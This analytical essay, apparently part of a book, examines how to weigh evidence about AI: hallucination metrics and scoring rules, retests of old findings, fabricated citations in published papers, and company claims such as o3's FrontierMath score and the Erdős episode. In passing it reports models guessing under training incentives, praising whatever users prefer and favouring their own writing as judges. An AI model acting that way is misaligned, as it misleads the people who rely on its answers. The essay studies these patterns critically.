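If a model is 60% confident in an answer, its expected score under the usual scoring is 0.6 points for answering and zero for abstaining, so it should answer. With *t* = 0.75, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Under the same rule, the honest model in the earlier example keeps its 50 points, while the guesser scores 54 − 46 × 3 = −84.

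The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from scoring. Developers choose what to reward in training and don't have to copy a public leaderboard's scoring rule. Blaming benchmarks is also convenient for a company whose models are tested on them. Still, there is some independent reason to think that training can make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the base model's confidence matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions. They note that later training with rewards can weaken this match.

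Declining to answer when unsure is therefore a partly separate skill from knowing the answer. This makes it harder to infer a model's ability from its hallucinations, because a model with more knowledge may also be more likely to guess when it doesn't know.

### What a hallucination rate counts

Published hallucination rates often can't be compared because they use different denominators. The two models below are hypothetical, and both were asked the same 100 questions.

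| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 40% | 30% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers attempted | 67% | 33% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 75% |

The newer model answers three times as many questions correctly and gives fewer false answers. But by the last measure, its hallucination rate is 75%, up from 50% for the older model. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, uses this measure for the "hallucination rate" in its AA-Omniscience test. It is a sensible way to test whether a model guesses when it doesn't have the answer. But a reader who sees "75%" will probably think that three quarters of the model's answers are false, when one third are.

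A low rate can also mislead, because a model that answers every question with "I don't know" is useless but has a rate of zero by the first and last measures.

The choice of questions affects the measured hallucination rate at least as much as the choice of denominator. SimpleQA, a widely used test, asks short factual questions with a single indisputable answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 in its reasoning mode reached 95.1% accuracy on it with web search. About 3% of the test's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so there is hardly any room for improvement. On LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics, GPT-5 models hallucinated in about 1% of their claims even without search.

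Fan and colleagues wrote 950 questions intended to still be difficult for current models, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Another language model plays the user and asks follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite a source for its factual claims. For all but the programming questions, a judging program then splits the answers into single claims, searches for each source, reads its full text where it can and checks whether it supports the claim. The hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that fail this check.

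The strongest system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, failed on about 30% of claims with web search and about 60% without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also failed on about 30% with search.

These figures are startling next to 1% and 5%, but a failed claim isn't always false. A claim fails if its source doesn't exist or doesn't say what the model attributes to it, so a true statement with the wrong footnote counts as a hallucination. In one example from the paper, the model cited the right source for SimpleQA but said that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", whereas its designers chose questions with answers that should not change. An error like this would matter to a lawyer or doctor, because the citation looks fine until someone reads the source. Search helps a model find real sources, but it doesn't guarantee that the model reports them correctly.

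The judge is also a language model, and Fan and colleagues tested it against two postgraduates on about 120 claims from ten answers. It agreed with the students' consensus on whether a reference was right in 97.0% of judgements, but on whether the source supported the content in only 87.9%. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on the second question. Because the judge disagreed with the students about support for roughly one claim in eight, the 30% could easily be several points out, though the judge is far too accurate for the true figure to be 1%. The sample was also small and came from only one of the four subjects.

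The 30% estimate applies to hard questions, in conversations where early mistakes can lead to later ones, and to systems that newer ones have since replaced. Users who ask about well-known topics should see far fewer errors. Specialists who ask about obscure topics may see this many, and they are the most likely to rely on the answers.

### Whether better models hallucinate less

Fan and colleagues found that a model's capacity and its use of reasoning both affect how often it hallucinates. Turning reasoning on lowered the rate, but more reasoning did not always lower it further. They cite Ravichander and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models generally hallucinate less than smaller ones when a question has an answer, but not necessarily when the model should decline to answer. They also cite Song and colleagues (2025), who warn that training with rewards can make models less willing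 to refuse questions that have no answer. Both results would be expected if knowing answers and declining to answer are different skills.

*HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against artificial worlds whose facts the testers know. On its hardest grid-world settings, GPT-5.5 hallucinated more often than o3, an older OpenAI model, with an average rate of 17.1% compared with 15.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 17.8% with reasoning and 19.5% without.

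This is weak evidence that newer models are worse. The average covers only twelve settings, and GPT-5.5's rate ranged from zero in two of them to 37.5% in another, so a gap of 1.6 points between models means very little. The subset also contains only settings in which at least five models had hallucination rates of 20% or more, and choosing problems that many models share will make the models look alike. But the result counts against the assumption that a more capable model must do better on every kind of hallucination.

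Hallucination rate and ability are only loosely related, so each is weak evidence about the other. A model with a high hallucination rate isn't necessarily weak, because it may have learned a great deal and guess at the rest. Nor does a mathematics medal show that a model's citations are accurate. Fan and colleagues mention that language models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet even the strongest system in their own test failed on about 30% of its claims.

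### Fifty old findings on new models

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and looked up every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. People still quote results like this as facts about AI in general. Queen and Zou (*The shelf life of LLM findings*, 2026) sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented citations, though some still did.

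This was one of 50 widely cited findings that Queen and Zou, both at Stanford, retested. They used 20 models of various sizes from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, including models with open and closed weights. For each finding, they repeated the original set-up on the models and fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with release date. They counted a finding as "expired" if the effect in September 2026 was a fifth or less of its size in the original paper.

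| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | miscounting letters, arithmetic in unusual number bases, missing facts in the middle of a long text, fake citations, dropping a right answer when the user objects |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | trouble reversing a learned fact, invented names of software packages, hallucination in niche subjects, social biases, vulnerability to malicious instructions |
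| Persisting | 8 | 16% | mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | preferring its own writing when it acts as a judge, praising whatever the user prefers, poor random numbers |

Most of the findings had disappeared or shrunk substantially within 15 months of publication. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a summary of a report in Nature, models stopped overcomplicating simple mathematical problems about six weeks after researchers described this behavior. But their disproportionate tendency to describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

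The hallucination findings are split between the first two rows. The finding on fake citations in literature reviews expired, while those on niche subjects and invented software packages only weakened. This is roughly the split one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' theory and Fan and colleagues' test. A model trained on a wide range of text can cite real works on a well-studied topic and still hallucinate where sources are few.

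Mistakes that seem to come from missing skills have mostly faded, while those that seem to reflect taste or deference have lasted longer. Flattery only partly fits this pattern. Models have become much less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure, but more likely to praise what the user already favours. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception no longer hold, about the same proportion as for reasoning (five of nine).

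The 44% may not generalize, because Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, and developers read famous papers about their own products' failures. Obscure failures may last longer because nobody is working on them. Marcus's objection to Casey Newton also applies here, since prompts from a 2023 paper may have entered the training data of a 2026 model. A model could also have learned to handle this kind of request without becoming more truthful elsewhere. A retest with new, unpublished topics would be more convincing, and it would be inexpensive.

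Another problem is that famous findings tend to be striking, and striking effects often shrink when someone repeats the experiment, even if nothing else has changed. Queen and Zou include reproduction checks, which should help with this. There are also only 50 findings. If they were a random sample from the literature, which they aren't, the margin of error on 44% would be about 14 points either way.

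The finding could also count as "expired" while a model still invented one citation in nine, because the threshold is a fifth of 55%, or 11%. The verdict comes from a trend across many models, and Queen and Zou say that an effect may remain strong in some of them. The newest models do much better than the threshold here. Turner (2026), in a commentary also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads their charts as showing fabricated citations at or near zero for the best current models. Queen and Zou published the study as a web page, and no journal has reviewed it yet.

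Even with these reservations, the 55% figure can no longer be used to describe the leading models, though it remains a sound result about the ChatGPT of 2023. The objection that the retest was too easy on the new models is fair, but it needs new measurements to support it.

### More fake references in print

So far, invented citations are becoming more common in the scientific literature, which we wouldn't expect if models had almost stopped producing them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large archives. The number of references to works that don't exist rose sharply once language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. They were especially common in fields that adopted AI quickly, in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance, and among small teams and early-career researchers.

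*AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, in The Decoder, describes a separate audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers, published in The Lancet by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. The rate of fabricated references rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 by the end of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

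The two audits found trends in the same direction but very different rates. Papers in the Lancet audit had about 39 references each, so the rate at the end of 2025 works out to about one fabricated reference in 7,700. Yin's estimate implies more than one in 760 for the same year. Part of the difference may be that Yin included preprints, which appear without peer review. The methods also differ. Topaz's team counted a reference as fabricated only if four databases had no record of its title.

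Neither figure measures how often models invent references, because nobody knows how many references in these papers came from a model. If researchers use models twenty times as much and the models fabricate a fifth as often, the number of fabrications still quadruples. Many authors also use old or free models, or don't let the model search. Topaz told Nature that wider use of models, including older ones, probably caused the increase. The Lancet team did not rule out other causes, such as businesses that sell fake papers or changes in how databases index papers.

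Biomedical papers also typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so papers from early 2026 mostly show how authors used the models of 2025. The audits can't yet show whether the models of late 2026 will bring the numbers down.

So the retest and the audits can both be right. The retest is better evidence of what the newest models do when asked for a literature review, while the audits are better evidence of the harm hallucination does in practice, which depends on which model people use and whether they check its answers. Editors are right to check every reference, however well the newest model scores, and so are judges, because some court filings have cited invented cases.

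### How old the evidence is

Academic publishing is slow by comparison. Turner cites an April 2026 PLOS One article reporting that doctoral students consistently beat "generative AI" on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The journal had received the manuscript in December 2025, and the researchers acknowledged the limitation in their discussion. Turner doesn't fault the experiment, but he objects to drawing a conclusion about generative AI in general from a test of one old model.

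Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) reports that such delays are common. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life". Findings like those Queen and Zou retested last about 16 months on average after publication, according to an estimate UA.News reports from Nature. If a study is published a year after its experiment, the models it describes may be two or three generations old before the finding stops holding.

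Finlayson also said that AI companies spend their time building models that address the problems people have observed. Publishing a failure therefore tells companies what to fix, which is an argument for publishing and may be one reason famous failures disappear so fast. It also means that the disappearance of one failure is only modest evidence about failures nobody has reported.

A sceptic who cites a failure should therefore say which model produced it and when, and ideally try it again. An enthusiast should also check an old failure before dismissing it, because 28 of Queen and Zou's 50 findings had not expired. The date matters more for claims about how often a model does something than for claims that it can do it at all. If a 2024 model could find a relevant precedent, that remains true, and its successors probably can too. But the rate at which it invented precedents may be badly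 out of date within a year or so.

People can judge new models from daily use without waiting out the delay, but their standards change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one or declare both bad. All the votes were on pairs of models that had not changed during that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024.

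The models were fixed, so the cause had to be the voters, their questions or the website. Chen and colleagues found the same rise after allowing for the language and difficulty of the questions and for changes to the site. The rise also appeared within individual voters, though they could be tracked only roughly, by network address. Voters' choices between the two answers stayed stable in 2024, so they had become harder to please rather than careless.

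Across the whole site, a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet users rated both answers bad in 20.6% of votes in August 2024, compared with 19.4% at the start. Users judging by their own satisfaction would have noticed almost no progress. The votes cover answers of all kinds, not just hallucinations, and they end in August 2024. Still, someone who feels that chatbots make things up as much as ever may be judging today's answers by a standard that has risen as the models improved. A count of checked citations would be a better guide than that impression.

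## What a company's own claims are worth

A company can count checked citations as well as anyone, and the first figures on a new model usually come from the company that built it. The student's brother, who dismissed an executive's prediction because the executive had subscriptions to sell, would reject those figures too. He is right that the motive matters, and a likelihood ratio can show how much.

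Suppose a company would announce some ability with probability 0.95 if its model had it and 0.6 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6. Someone who was 50% confident that the model had the ability before the announcement should now be about 61% confident, and someone who started at 5% should be at about 8%. So the brother is nearly right that he can ignore this company, but its announcement should still make him slightly more confident that the model has the ability.

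A worse exaggerator would make the announcement with probability 0.95 whether or not the system had the ability. The ratio is then exactly 1, and the listener who started at 50% stays there. At worst, a habit of exaggeration makes a claim worthless as evidence. To conclude that the claim "is not true", the brother needs evidence that the ability is missing, and the habit doesn't provide it.

An announcement is evidence against an ability if a company that lacks the ability is more likely to make it than a company that has it. This can happen when a company with the ability would usually have done something more convincing. Suppose a firm with a working product would usually put it on sale, and would show a rehearsed video instead only 20% of the time, while a firm without one would show the video 60% of the time. The video then has a likelihood ratio of one third, so a listener who thought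 there was a 50% chance that the firm had a working product should lower that to 25%. A modest claim can also be evidence against a stronger one. If a company says its model "assists" accountants, it probably can't truthfully say that the model replaces them.

Silence can be more informative than either claim. The first company's probabilities of 0.95 and 0.6 mean that it stays silent 5% of the time when it has the ability and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for silence is therefore one eighth, which should lower a listener's estimate that the company has the ability from 50% to about 11%. When a company that publishes every good score leaves out a well-known test, readers have reason to suspect a poor result.

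Repeating a claim adds almost no evidence. If the chief executive says something in an interview, the company's blog repeats it and three newspapers quote the blog, all five reports have the same source and should count as one. A careless reader might multiply by 1.6 for each one and end up 91% confident.

A claim is much stronger evidence if outsiders can check it quickly, because the company risks more by exaggerating, even though its motive to do so is the same. Suppose the likelihood of exposure within a week cuts the chance of a false announcement from 0.6 to 0.1. The ratio then rises to 9.5, and a listener who was 50% confident in the claim becomes about 90% confident.

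### What sponsorship does to drug research

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI companies. Medical researchers have at least measured how sponsors affect published research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, collected 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded by others.

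Sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies (with a 95% confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37), and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions matched their own results only 0.83 times as often, though only six papers had looked at this. There were too few data on side effects to draw a conclusion. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

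The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of the standard checks for bias and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias that the standard checks can't explain. A company can run a flawless trial but choose the question because the answer would be flattering, for instance by comparing its drug with a weak rival. Companies may also prefer to pay for trials they have good reason to expect will succeed, which would produce some of the same pattern without any distortion.

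Even if sponsored trials come out favourable only 1.27 times as often as independent ones, a favourable result can be much weaker evidence that a drug works. In an invented example, half of all new drugs work, and independent trials come out favourable for 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. Half of all independent trials are then favourable, and a favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 4. Sponsored trials would come out favourable 63.5% of the time. If all the extra favourable results are for useless drugs, 47% of useless drugs now get one, and the ratio falls to 1.7. A reader who gave a drug a 50% chance of working would raise that to 63% after a favourable sponsored trial, compared with 80% after an independent one.

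Drug companies usually have to satisfy a regulator before they can sell a drug, and they often register a trial's plan in advance. An AI company can try a model on thirty tests, publish the twelve best scores and start selling the same day, so bias could easily be larger in AI than in medicine. The mismatch between results and conclusions is the finding from medicine that applies most directly to AI, and it is a reason to read a company's table of results before its headline.

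### The o3 score

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, then its most powerful reasoning model, had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Most rival models scored about 2%. In April 2025 Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test, found that the released version of o3 scored about 10%, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* (2025).

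OpenAI could have got the higher figure without inventing anything. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen had said in December that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute", meaning a very large computing budget for each question. The results OpenAI published at the time also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. ARC Prize, an organisation that had tested an early version of o3 on its own puzzles, said every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. The problems had changed as well, from a set of 180 to one of 290.

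The December figure was probably true of a system in OpenAI's laboratory, and even Epoch's 10% was about five times what most rivals had scored in December. But the figure was a poor guide for customers, who got a smaller model that used less computing power. Testers can raise or lower almost any benchmark score by changing the computing power and the software around the model.

OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that an AI company was funding the test. Fortune (2025) called it "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician personally believed OpenAI's score but said that Epoch couldn't vouch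 for it until it had run its own test.

He was right to keep the two apart. Secret sponsorship is a reason to think OpenAI more likely to announce a false score, which makes the announcement weaker evidence, but it doesn't show what the score really was. Epoch's April test could show that, at least for the released model, and by then who had paid for the problems mattered much less than the size of the model and the budget.

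### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025 the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck correctly posted that GPT-5 had found a 20-year-old solution to one of the problems on the site. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that the mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and had made progress on eleven more. It also says that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

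Weil's post had described problems as "unsolved" when they were only listed as open on Bloom's site. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because he lists a problem as open whenever he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves it. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised, as Nusca reported in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025).

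This claim was easy to check, and the person best placed to check it did so almost at once. That should have made a false announcement unlikely, but it still happened. The most natural explanation is that Weil misread his colleagues' posts. If so, it is too narrow to ask only whether a company would lie, because enthusiastic people who pass on good news without checking it can raise the rate of false announcements as much as liars can. The Decoder criticizes Bubeck more harshly, because he knew what GPT-5 had contributed but also used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions".

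Even after the correction, GPT-5 had shown a real ability to search the literature. Bloom himself called this "useful and impressive enough", and Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, sees such searches as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. They are most valuable when the relevant papers are scattered or use different words for the same thing. The result is odd given the hallucination argument, because chatbots like GPT-5 are famous for inventing references, yet it found ten real ones that a specialist didn't know about.

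The episode suggests that OpenAI had few new proofs from GPT-5 to show in October 2025. If the model had been settling open problems, OpenAI's staff would have boasted about those instead of counting old papers. This inference applies only to that model and that month. Later AI systems solved some open Erdős problems, with proofs that others could verify.

### Huang on hallucination

On 6 February 2026 (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, *Nvidia CEO Huang*, 2026), Jensen Huang told CNBC that AI had become "super useful, no longer hallucinating". Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that language models run on. Shares in Meta, Amazon and Google, three of Nvidia's biggest customers, had just fallen because investors disliked their plans to spend even more on AI infrastructure. In the same interview, Huang argued that AI companies with twice the computing power would have four times the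 revenue.

The statement was false if taken literally. In the HalluHard test, which Fan and colleagues published the same month, even the strongest system tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, failed on about 30% of its claims.

The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* allows that Huang may have misspoken and meant that models hallucinate much less than before. Results on HalluHard's questions about research papers, reported in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, give that reading some support. With search turned on, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7%, and the share not supported by their source fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. A viewer who no longer saw invented sources might well agree with Huang if she didn't check whether the real ones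 supported the claims. But lawyers and doctors still need someone to check a model's answers if it hallucinates even rarely.

The Decoder is replying to a false statement from an interested party, but it goes too far when it says that hallucination follows from the way language models work and can't be patched away. Kalai and colleagues make a good case that hallucination is avoidable.

Huang has also said the opposite. In *Trustworthy AI that does not lie is still many years away*, Braun reports a talk in Hong Kong at which Huang said that hallucination would be a problem for years to come. Huang had a commercial interest in selling chips on both occasions. If we discounted everything he says because of that interest, we would have to reject the Hong Kong statement along with the CNBC one, although the Hong Kong statement was much closer to the truth.

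### The enzyme

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. They first noticed it as an odd row of repeats in bacterial DNA.

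Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to look for interesting examples of reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that the search used 949 sessions of Claude, ran for 21.5 hours and covered about 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. According to NDTV Profit's *Claude Uncovers CRISPR Like Previously Unknown Enzyme System Hidden in Bacteriophages*, the sessions found more than 200,000 of the enzymes and narrowed them to 3,500 candidates, then to 20. In one of these, a session found a long row of repeats beside the enzyme's gene while reading the raw DNA. People did the laboratory work, which showed that the virus turns the row of repeats into separate short pieces of RNA, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

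A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described the same thing. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes an email in which he calls it "essentially the same finding." He had put drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems into his private Claude account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he couldn't prove it. He says information about his research may somehow have entered the model's training, but he thinks it more plausible that Anthropic's search involved more prior knowledge and human guidance than "autonomous discovery" suggests. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre's work took four years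 and includes a denial from Anthropic.

It helps to take Anthropic's announcement apart, because the evidence for its pieces differs a great deal:

- **The system exists.** The DNA is in a public database, and Mestre, who has every reason to be critical, says that he found it too. This is about as secure as an unreviewed result can be.
- **It was new.** A 2021 paper had already described the enzyme and a stretch of DNA beside it, as Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out. Anthropic added the repeats, a partner gene and the proposal that the three belong together. Nobody seems to have published that before, but if Mestre is right, somebody knew it.
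- **Claude found it with little help.** This is the real dispute. In their preprint, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, cite session transcripts in which Claude spots the repeats by reading the sequence. The transcripts are good evidence about that step. They are weaker evidence about who chose the enzyme family, the database and the shortlist, and they can't rule out that the model had met the pattern in training.
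- **It may be a new way to edit genes.** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspects so. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told reporters that the results "don't demonstrate gene editing". So far this is only a hope.

Ilya Finkelstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists and that its lead author came from the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. He thinks AI tools are very good at tedious searches "when orchestrated by experts in the field". Gustavo Sudre, of King's College London, still sees "a real shift" in Claude having to judge for itself what was interesting in the data.

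Independent discovery is also quite possible. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers posted a report of similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes, found with a model trained only on DNA. Anthropic could help settle the matter by publishing the full instructions and repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first uploaded anything. If the older model also finds the repeats, leaked research can't be the explanation.

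### False claims about a product and about a technology

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It had started in 2015 as a chatbot for fighting traffic tickets and later claimed that customers could use it to sue for assault without a lawyer. In September 2024 the FTC, the US agency that polices false advertising, charged that the company had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human one and had hired no lawyers to check the quality of its output. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits, and to stop saying that it could replace a lawyer unless it had evidence. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* notes that the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

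The FTC's complaint against DoNotPay was mainly that nobody had checked whether its product worked. Cases like this are therefore weak evidence that AI can't do legal work, though people sometimes cite them as such. The product's failings date from 2021 to 2023, mostly before language models good enough to draft a brief were on sale, and a better legal tool would look just as bad in court if its maker had skipped the tests. In the extreme case, a firm sells "AI" that is really human clerks, and the fraud shows nothing about AI because the product contained none.

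Huang's claim was different because it was about the technology as a whole. Critics could refute it with a single good current model that still invents things, and they had many, whereas refuting a claim that a particular company's product works requires testing that product. The o3 case falls in between, since OpenAI's statement was probably right about what its technology could do and wrong as a description of the product it later released.

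A buyer should usually care more about the product, and Coyne gives buyers good advice to ask similar organisations whether they were satisfied and to run their own tests before signing anything. Someone who wants to know what AI can do should care more about the technology. Ten fraudulent start-ups are a reason to trust the eleventh less, but they are weak evidence about the technology, since swindlers enter any field that excites investors, whether or not its technology works.

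### Figures that outsiders can't check

AI companies also report how much of their own work AI now does, such as the share of their code a model wrote or the share of research projects it led. Outsiders can't verify these figures because the code and project records are private. A bigger problem is that outsiders often can't tell what the figures mean.

"Written by AI" might cover a whole program that a model produced from one sentence of instructions, or the end of a line that a programmer accepted with a keystroke. Counting lines overstates the model's share if it writes at greater length than a person would. Writing code is also only part of a programmer's job, so even an accurate share of the code doesn't measure the model's share of the work. If programmers spend 30% of their time writing code and a model takes over 80% of that writing, it frees 24% of their time, and they can do 1/0.76,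 or about 1.3 times, as much work. If checking the model's code takes half the time they saved, the figure falls to 1/0.88, or about 1.14. "AI writes 80% of our code" can therefore be true at a company whose programmers have become 14% more productive, and also at one where they have become three times as productive because the model does the testing and design work too.

"Led by AI" is even vaguer, because someone has to decide who led. If the company has its own model rate the work, the model's mistakes about what counts as good research could affect both the work and the grade in the same direction.

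I think a company's figures for how much of its code AI writes have some value. If a company claimed that AI wrote most of its code but hardly used it, hundreds of employees would know, and some of them would talk. That makes it risky to invent a figure, but there is almost no risk in using a generous definition of code written by AI. So a very high figure is decent evidence that the model writes a lot of the code, but poor evidence of how much faster the company works. A series of rising figures is more informative than a single one, provided the company keeps the definition fixed and doesn't stop publishing when the figures are disappointing.

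Outside auditors could check most of this with little work. If the company published its definition and let them draw 200 changes to its code at random, they could estimate a true share of 80% to within about 6 percentage points. They could also ask the programmers how long each change would have taken by hand, which is closer to what readers want to know.

### Admissions

By the same reasoning, some company statements are very strong evidence. Suppose a company would admit to a serious weakness 30% of the time when its model has one and 1% of the time when it doesn't. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 30, which raises a listener's probability that the weakness is real from 50% to about 97%.

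When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it reported that they hallucinated more than its older reasoning models. On its own test of questions about people, o3 gave false answers 33% of the time. o4-mini did so 48% of the time, about three times the rate of the earlier o1. OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to make this up, so sceptics are right to rely on these figures even though they come from a company describing its own product.

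Anthropic's enzyme preprint also includes a weak result. Yoon and colleagues asked seven of Anthropic's models to describe the same DNA sequence. When the sequence was in the prompt, the four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When it was in files that the models had to open with analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%, and in 39% of its attempts it never read a stretch long enough to contain two repeats. Infobae takes this to mean that models miss things when they delegate the reading that they would find by reading the sequence themselves. Reporting the weak result also makes the 90% figure more believable, because a team that only wanted to impress would have left it out.

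Some admissions do a company less harm than they seem to. When Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor on MRCR, a test of picking out the right item from many similar ones in a long text, Anthropic published the score. It also said it was phasing the test out because its distractions don't reflect how people use long documents. The complaint may be fair, but a company has an obvious reason to find fault with a test on which its score has just dropped. Criticism of a test deserves much more weight when it comes from a company that leads on it.

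We also can't count on companies to disclose all their serious weaknesses. If they disclose 30% of them, a document that lists few is only mild evidence that few exist.

### Warnings of danger

AI companies regularly say that their products could be dangerous. Many critics believe these warnings are advertising, although they appear to be statements against interest, since few manufacturers tell customers that their goods may help criminals or escape control.

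They argue that when a company warns that its model is dangerous, it is also claiming that the model is powerful. A model that can break into any computer must be very good at programming, and investors may notice the skill more than the danger. If the company also withholds the model on safety grounds, nobody else can check the claim, and the company gets attention without having to release anything. It might even be hiding that the model isn't ready. Coyne makes the related complaint that extreme predictions about AI, both hopeful and fearful, draw attention away from systems that already make bad decisions about hiring, loans and welfare. This complaint doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

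The other side thinks warning about a product is a strange way to sell it to businesses. Customers who fear the product may not buy it, and legislators who believe the warnings may restrict it. Companies have also published safety reports admitting training mistakes that outsiders would have struggled to discover, which advertising doesn't require. Scripps News suggests that biological discoveries give AI executives good news to counter "the doomsaying surrounding their products", which they would have little reason to do if the doomsaying were good for business. The people with the bleakest views, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, don't sell AI models.

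Both effects are probably real, and they may work on different audiences. The same warning could attract investors and worry a hospital's lawyers. So a general warning about future AI deserves about as much weight as a general promise about it. A warning deserves more weight if the company gives something up, for example by delaying a release. Even if the motive for a warning were entirely commercial, the product could still be unsafe.

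Warnings are most useful when they describe an ability that others can test. In 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at attacking software. Anthropic reported that the model could turn bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with about 1% for an earlier model. The test used a copy of Firefox without some of its defences, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%. Anthropic published the lower figure too, but the people who passed on the warning mostly repeated the higher one. Official testers have since tried the model themselves.

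## What benchmark scores can bear

Claude Mythos Preview's success against Firefox depended heavily on two bugs in the test, even though the model stayed the same. Most published figures on AI ability come from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores depend on the test in the same way.

### Hallucination is already in the score

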